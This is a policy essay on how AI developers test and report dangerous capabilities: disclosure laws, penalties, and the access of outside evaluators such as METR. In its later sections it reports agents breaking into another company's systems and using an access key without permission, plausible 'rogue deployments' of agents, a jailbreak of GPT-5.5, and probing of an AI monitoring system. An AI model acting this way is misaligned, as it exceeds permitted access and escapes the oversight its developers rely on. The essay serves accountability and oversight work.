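Speed is a constraint even for an evaluator with full access. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial, the standard method for testing drugs, to see whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. It randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. AI seemed to help with individual steps but did not significantly increase the share of people who completed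 all three core tasks.

Most experts had expected a larger effect, partly because models were already beating them on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial is therefore a reason not to judge danger from benchmarks alone. But it was so small that it could have missed a doubling of the success rate. If the groups were equal in size and 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 22% of the AI group would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Some participants also used the models poorly, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped them find mistakes.

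METR later published five lessons by one of the people who ran the trial. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't wait for an eight-week experiment, let alone the preparation. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost, but it took four people more than a year, and staff were harder to find than money.

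The METR article proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any release, and using them to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. At the pace of that summer, about 13 frontier models would come out between trials. This may be tolerable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back.

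### Should governments approve AI models before release?

Carpenter and Ezell explain why approval gives a regulator so much influence. A regulator probably demands stronger evidence than a company would demand of itself, so the company tests more. A company that plans more products also wants to keep the regulator's trust. This second incentive could be strong for AI developers because they release models so often. Volkswagen's confession is an example of it, since the company needed certificates for the following year's cars.

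OpenAI's own policy, under which it delayed Astra, works in a similar way. But the company's managers make the decision, and they can change the policy.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that governments could simply copy drug approval for AI. A drug regulator knows what it has approved, because a molecule has a fixed structure. A customer can change what an AI model can do by fine-tuning it or building a new scaffold, and it is unclear when the result should count as a new product. The company that deploys a model also may not be the one that trained it, and may lack the information or staff to test it properly.

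Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a common side effect, and doctors can measure it and estimate its frequency. Nobody has comparable statistics for an AI-assisted catastrophe, and testers tend to examine dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, when regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

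Enforcement would be difficult too. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face far less oversight than banks. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, or small laboratories could build powerful models secretly. But training a leading model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect it. Carpenter and Ezell add that lax countries don't always lead strict ones to loosen their rules. European drug regulation used to be less demanding than American regulation, but it moved towards the American standard.

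Defining the product looks solvable. Drug companies already need permission for certain changes to a drug's manufacture or label, and an AI regulator could similarly require a new review after specified kinds of training. The lack of good tests is a more serious objection. If tests can't establish that a model is safe, approval will depend on judgement, and the developer will usually have more information than the regulator. The regulator's veto would also give developers more to gain from weak elicitation, because they would face a ban where they now face a delay under their own policies. If a developer won approval this way, customers might trust the officially approved model too much.

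Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and they expect regulators to learn what a stricter system would need by using lighter rules and better tests first. They also acknowledge that waiting is dangerous because the worst harms from AI might be irreversible. A narrower approval rule seems easier to defend for now. It could cover only models whose developers want to publish the weights, and only dangers that testers can measure reasonably well, such as some kinds of cyberattack.

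### What can regulators use without a veto?

A regulator can require testing, audits or disclosure without the power to approve products. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulators can impose detailed testing rules largely because companies need their permission to sell. The trial results still missing from the American website show that a reporting duty can go unmet when permission to sell does not depend on it. An AI regulator without approval power would therefore need penalties that it is willing to use.

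Good Laboratory Practice would probably be the easiest to apply to AI evaluation. A developer could log every test run, including failed and abandoned ones, preserve the original entries, have staff outside the development team check them, and open the logs to inspectors. This should be cheaper than in an animal laboratory because software can record each run automatically. Inspectors could then catch invented scores and missing runs, although they might still overlook a badly chosen test.

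AI developers could also have a duty to report adverse findings. A developer whose test suggests a serious new danger would have to tell a regulator promptly, even if it has not yet decided whether to release the model. The duty could cover incidents during internal use, such as an OpenAI model's use of an access key without permission. The regulator would also have to require certain tests, so that developers don't benefit from not testing. Public registration of planned tests would help outsiders see which ones never produced a published result, whereas AI disclosure laws mainly concern what a developer must publish about a model.

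Standard protocols transfer only partly to AI evaluation. Regulators could standardize how developers count attempts, treat refusals and describe elicitation, while keeping the tasks secret and changing them regularly. Secrecy would stop developers from training a model on the tasks in advance, and unannounced tests of the product on sale would make it harder to prepare a special variant for testing.

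Government evaluators could also publish more of their own findings. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters explaining why it would not approve a drug, with some commercial details removed. According to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, analysts think companies have since become more forthcoming about the FDA's decisions, because investors can check what they say. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, could similarly publish summaries of its completed evaluations, even though it can't reject a model.

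Cheap measures may also help. The FDA does not publicly track which sponsors have broken the reporting law, so Oxford researchers do this in the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online list of overdue trials. The founder of TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, says that simple reminders from European regulators have often raised reporting rates. He has long argued for such reminders, so independent figures would be more convincing. Lawsuits also add some pressure. Mondaq's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* warns that injured patients could use a missing result in court as evidence that a company hid a risk, even if the FDA never fines it.

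## What must developers disclose, and what if they mislead?

The European Union and three American states require large AI developers to report how they assessed a model's most serious risks, and can fine them for misleading reports. Developers still choose most of the tests, and they can release a model in the EU or the United States without a regulator's approval. Drug companies, by comparison, report most reliably when they need such approval. As of early October 2026, no authority appears to have penalised the developer of a leading model for misreporting an evaluation.

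California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

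| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
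| Tests required | "State of the art" evaluations | Those in the developer's own framework | As in California | As in California |
| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office in full, the public sometimes in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary, and an auditor |
| Deadline for results | Release of the model | Release of the model | Release of the model | Release of the model |
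| Deadline for serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Grounds for redaction | National security law, in the AI Office's copy | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

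### Who has to report?

Under the state laws, a general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU rules but not the state laws, regardless of how dangerous it was.

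A company that only hosts another developer's model or builds products on it has no duties under the New York act (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, so the developer's location matters little. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

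Outsiders can't easily check how much computing power a developer used. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

### What does the European Union require?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke misbehaviour, and to document the work. The act does not define what a good evaluation involves, as El Filali and Bedar observed. Much of the missing detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

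A signatory gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It can take up to 15 more working days if it supplies an interim report. The full report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid. Reed and colleagues found this detail missing from all three model reports they examined. The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering or alarming transcripts. The code also calls for elicitation at least as good as the state of the art.

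The public sees much less. Signatories have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking these rules or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Negligence is enough for a fine, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to deceive. It can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to withdraw it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but for models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

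### What do the American states require?

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses models against them and responds to the results. The law does not name any test that the developer must run. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a model report.

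This rule should help in cases like the improved o1, which OpenAI's system card did not cover. But SB 53 leaves each developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold can update a model several times without publishing new results.

The public report is due only when outsiders get access to the model. For models it uses internally, a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

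Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a bad test result does not by itself count as one. Most of the definition requires actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. American chemical makers have a stricter duty, because they must report substantial risks even when no harm has occurred.

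New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of this wording but is slightly more demanding. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and the state has to agree to its schedule for internal assessments. Developers must also file a statement of who owns them, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file it or failing to correct false information in it. The most useful provision lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

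The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, adds an audit requirement. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent organisation to check whether it has complied with the disclosure rules. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that it read them on company premises and take no notes. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions. The attorney general's copy appears to have the same redactions, even though only the attorney general can bring a case. The bill also requires summaries of test results to be machine-readable, which would help software such as the Evaluation Cards system find gaps.

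Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The audit does independently verify compliance, but the auditor does not have to repeat any test or decide whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 also concern outside checks. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and limit their conflicts of interest.

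### How lawmakers softened the rules

Legislators weakened both of the earlier state laws before they took effect. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for good-faith statements, and made assessments of models in internal use confidential instead of public. In New York, the March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and the penalty for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also defined large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power.

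A federal law could still override all three, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress had not replaced the state laws by early October 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker complained when he signed the Illinois act in July that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

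### Which false statements do the state laws forbid?

All three states ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside model reports too, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

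SB 53 is narrow, however, because it concerns catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Meta's use of a special Llama 4 variant to climb a chatbot ranking would not qualify. A developer that exaggerates its model's coding score therefore risks liability under ordinary consumer protection law rather than SB 53.

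The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but the California and New York penalties apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue could break the rule without facing a fine under either act, although other laws on deception might apply.

The ban also doesn't cover a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions have to be met, so sincere belief doesn't excuse a careless claim. Some exception like this is necessary because evaluation results are uncertain, and a developer's honest estimate may turn out to be wrong. But the exception also makes motivated judgement easier to defend, since an employee who looked for faults only in tests with unwelcome results may sincerely believe that leaving those tests out was right.

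A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a different objection, that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and voluntary research posts, but it is less of a problem for model reports, because large developers have to publish their summaries. A lawyer might still advise a developer to write as little as possible.

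### Do company frameworks promise enough?

Since the state laws rely on each developer's own framework, a vague framework creates a weak legal duty. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

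Several of the weaknesses limit what outsiders can learn from test results. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" instead of a measurable condition. Companies often reserved the right to act "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Some commitments had become weaker in later versions, and without a list of changes, readers could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

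The scores measure what companies wrote, so actual practice could be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. Their criteria describe mature industries, and nuclear operators have decades of accident data that AI developers lack. The ratings also predate SB 53, which took effect the following month and may have led companies to rewrite their frameworks.

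Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. The law partly counters this by requiring the company to publish any material change to the framework within 30 days and to justify it, but the company can still weaken its testing policy.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. But a company that falsely and publicly claimed to follow it might be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which California could punish.

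### Ten tests, eight published results

Suppose a large American developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model worldwide. Eight results are below its warning levels. The other two, on troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses and on helping human hackers, are above them. The developer accurately reports the eight favourable results and does not mention the other two.

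In California, the first issue is whether the developer had to report the two missing results. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the "assessments of catastrophic risks" carried out under their framework, along with the results. If the framework lists the virus test, leaving it out looks like a violation. The developer could argue that the "assessment" is its overall judgement about biological weapons, which draws on every test, and that a summary need not mention them all. It could also describe the missing test as exploratory research outside the framework. The law does not define "assessment" or specify how much a summary may omit, so a court would have to decide.

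The hacking result is easier to leave out. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A test of how much the model helps a human hacker arguably falls outside that definition, even if the resulting attack could cause enormous damage.

Whether the report is misleading depends heavily on the wording around the eight results. "We ran eight tests" would be false. "Our testing found no dangerous capabilities" would be at least misleading, since the two omitted tests suggested otherwise. A bare table of eight scores is harder to judge. Most readers would assume that a safety report includes the bad news, and two results above the warning level would change many people's view of the model, so there is a good argument that the omission misleads them. Labeling the table "Selected results" would be more honest, but it would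 still conceal why the developer chose those eight.

The developer might reply that both missing tests were faulty. If its records show that staff found the fault before they saw the scores, or applied the same check to all ten tests, the good-faith exception would probably protect it. An internal message saying that the results would delay the launch would probably defeat that defence. The attorney general is unlikely to see such records or messages without an investigation, which is unlikely to begin if nobody outside the developer knows about the missing tests.

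Secrecy would not justify leaving out the virus test, because silently dropping a test is not redaction. A developer can redact details of the test to protect public safety, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the original for five years. If the developer blacked out the result and explained why, readers would still know that a ninth test existed.

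New York's law raises the same doubts, but its new office could settle them by requiring developers to list every test they ran for each risk, with the number of runs. This modest rule would replace a vague dispute about what a summary means with a simple check. In Illinois, the auditor could find the missing tests by comparing the framework with the developer's logs. But the auditor might not find them until months after the release, and would report on whether the developer had "substantially complied", a phrase that could excuse one or two omissions.

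In the EU, the outcome for a developer that signed the code depends on what it gave the AI Office. If it gave the office all ten results, publishing only eight could be lawful unless the public summary was itself misleading. If it gave the office only eight, it would have broken its commitments under the code and probably its duties under the act. The specific fine for incomplete information may not cover a report that the Commission did not formally request. But a developer would clearly risk a fine if the Commission asked for every result and it left out the two bad ones.

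The penalties also differ widely. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day), the minimum for a large developer. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, though a prosecutor might count each missing result and each misleading statement separately. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

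Suppose publishing the two bad results would delay the launch and cost the developer €10 million. A fine of about €1 million would not deter the developer from hiding them, even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of €600 million would outweigh the gain from hiding them if the chance of paying it were above about 1.7%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a developer has its reputation to consider, so the true numbers would be less extreme. Still, state penalties alone give a large developer little financial reason to publish a result that would delay an important release.

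### Has anyone been penalised?

The closest case involves a much smaller company, Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained seriously wrong, made-up information. Paxton's office alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. To support such a low rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

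Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't establish that it falsified anything. The company paid no fine but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures in future. The case shows that a state can challenge a published AI error rate under an ordinary consumer protection law, without a special AI statute.

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims that it could not support. The same principle could apply to a frontier developer that uses a misleading benchmark result to sell a model.

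On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation concerned AI safety. An investigation does not establish deception and may end without a case.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about safeguards rather than a hidden test result, but it illustrates a point Stelling and colleagues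 had made two months earlier, that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

The lack of penalties is weak evidence of how honestly developers report. By early October 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only nine months, the Commission had had the power to fine for only two, and the New York and Illinois acts had not yet taken effect. The attorney general would also need to learn about a missing result before bringing a case under SB 53, most likely from someone who had seen the developer's records.

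## Can employees and outside evaluators make results known?

A developer's employees and outside evaluators are most likely to know about a result missing from a model report, but neither group is free to publish it. Evaluators need the developer's permission to see its systems and often to report what they saw, while employees sign confidentiality agreements and can lose their jobs. In 2026 evaluators won more freedom to publish, especially at Anthropic. Employees have gained some legal protection for reporting to the authorities, but very little for telling the public about a result that their company could legally withhold.

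### How a developer can influence an outside evaluation

Before an evaluation that involves confidential access, the developer and the evaluator normally agree on what the evaluator may see and what it may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees these terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment based on non-public information.

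A developer that wants a reassuring outside report on how well its model can attack computer networks can make one more likely without falsifying anything. It could choose an evaluator with little experience of cyberattacks, supply an early checkpoint that follows instructions badly, and allow only four days for the work. It could also leave the model's refusals on and withhold its own results, so that the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the tests failed to elicit it. If it pays the evaluator, it can hint at further contracts, and if it controls publication, it can ask for softer wording in the draft. An evaluator that still publishes an unwelcome report might not get access to the next model. A developer could also do most of this for ordinary reasons, such as a tight launch schedule.

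Fear of losing access can influence an evaluator even if the developer never threatens to withdraw it. Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, which worked on the American government's unpublished security exercise. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Scientists who rely on funders are in a similar position, and nearly a fifth of the health researchers in McCrabb's survey reported some form of suppression.

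### Could the British government check GPT-5.5's safeguards?

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. Anthropic had kept its similarly capable Mythos model from the public, but OpenAI decided to sell GPT-5.5 widely and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, so it mattered a great deal whether the safeguards worked.

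The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final safeguards. Buyers therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that the final version was better than the earlier one the institute had jailbroken.

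The missing test might not have taken long. Suppose experts are equally likely to find a weakness in every hour of searching and need six hours on average. If OpenAI's changes had no effect, the experts would have had about a 5% chance of searching for 18 hours without finding one. Two or three days of testing the final version could have provided decent evidence that the safeguards had improved, although not that they were unbreakable.

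This was a gap in testing, with no sign that anyone suppressed a result. The public learned of the jailbreak and of the institute's failure to verify the repair. Transformer accepted that the final safeguards might be sound, but objected that the company made the decision alone and had no duty to listen to the institute. An evaluator in that position can tell people that something remains unchecked but can't make the developer wait.

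### What METR found inside Anthropic

Most outside evaluators test a model over the internet, without seeing inside the company that developed it. But in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks working with Anthropic's internal systems. Developers increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write their own software and run experiments. Anthropic monitors its agents for harmful behaviour, and the METR employee attacked some of the monitoring systems to look for weaknesses.

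The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR (2026) concluded that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator testing the model from outside would probably have missed it.

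The full 26-page report went to Anthropic, and METR circulated a redacted version to only some of its own staff. The secrecy was justified, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. But outsiders, and even most of METR, have to trust a small number of people on whether the weaknesses undermined Anthropic's claims. METR said it was looking for ways to include more detail in later reports.

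A developer can also invite an evaluator to review a report that the developer wrote. METR did this for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, so its review offers little protection against selective reporting.

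### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. The three investigators planned to spend two days on the premises but returned twice, for six days in all.

The extra days gave the investigators much better evidence. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The two sets overlapped somewhat, leaving about 1,300 transcripts in total. Under the original plan, the investigators would have seen less than a quarter of these, and agents involved in the attack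 would have been overrepresented.

The investigators also checked for missing records. The agents had left messages for one another, so they picked 100 of these messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Evaluators could use the same method to look for omitted test results, for example by randomly sampling entries from a developer's computing bills and asking to see the test behind each one.

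METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the limits of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates to be investigated, and the scope excluded OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned remedies and a later break-in to its systems. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. METR later argued, according to The Decoder, that independent investigators need to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour.

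The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them. These agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran most of the remaining 5% of the agents under investigation. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them, and found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A competitor's model would have been a more independent reader, but using one would have required OpenAI to let confidential transcripts leave its control.

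METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation, worth roughly $400,000. This is less of a conflict of interest than a fee would be, because METR could not spend it on salaries. OpenAI still controlled a resource the investigators needed to read the transcripts in time.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, and changed the public report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

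The investigators acknowledged a further source of bias. They worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents, and this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They stood by their conclusions, and the report still contained a detailed account of misconduct by OpenAI's models, but readers can't know what it would have said without that worry. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew on theirs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

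### Publishing without the company's approval

In May 2026, METR published a report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had more control over this report than it had under some earlier contracts, which required it to submit its reports for approval. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the companies which confidential facts it could disclose. It then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

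METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found it plausible that agents inside the four companies could have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, although the agents could not have made these deployments very hard to shut down. The companies did not prevent METR from publishing this unflattering conclusion.

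The participating companies had other ways to influence METR's report. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information. Suppose eight companies join such a project, and two leave after the evaluator finds serious problems at both. Readers would see six companies without serious problems and would not know that two had left. METR named its four participants, but under its terms a fifth could have left without readers knowing.

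The companies could also redact confidential information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without being flagged. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Careful researchers often drop weak claims, but METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

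A reader of METR's online summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as evaluation is voluntary, because an evaluator that loses access to the leading companies may have nothing left to evaluate, while a company that stops cooperating loses some credibility.

| Assessment | People and time | What the evaluators could see | Control over publication |
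|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the internal monitoring of agents | Full report went only to Anthropic |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | METR staff, assessing a one-month period | Internal models and confidential answers from four companies | No approval of the report, but redactions and a right to leave silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, with interviews | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
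| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, continuing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |

### Proposals for stronger outside evaluation

Charnock and colleagues want developers to host "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators would normally work in the developer's offices, test its live systems, read its documents and interview its staff. The developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason.

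Under this proposal, the assessments would run continuously, and evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first but could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. If evaluators found that a developer's monitoring system missed 30% of simulated attacks, for example, the developer could redact the description of the missed attacks but not the 30% figure. Serious problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the developer would have to publish its plans for fixing them.

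Charnock and colleagues mention that a contract could reassure developers worried about their reputations by letting them withdraw before the evaluator publishes its findings. A developer could then suppress an entire report instead of a few sentences. If developers insist on such a clause, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that an assessment began and that the developer ended it.

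Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches current best practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier developers generally. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole company as well as particular models. Auditors would take progressively less on trust at Levels 3 and 4, and at Level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

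Nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4, for technical and organisational reasons. A favourable audit today therefore can't rule out that the developer deceived its auditors. A Level 1 audit could easily miss a test that the developer never showed them. Printing the level on the front of each audit would discourage readers from treating a limited check as a full inspection.

Brundage's team also proposes ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body with government backing would oversee the auditors, as one does for the auditors of listed American companies. The proposal recommends urgently looking for ways to pay auditors without making them dependent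 on the companies they audit. Several of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted it. That interest doesn't justify rejecting the plan, but it is a reason to have someone other than evaluators set the rules.

### Have companies kept their promises about embedded evaluators?

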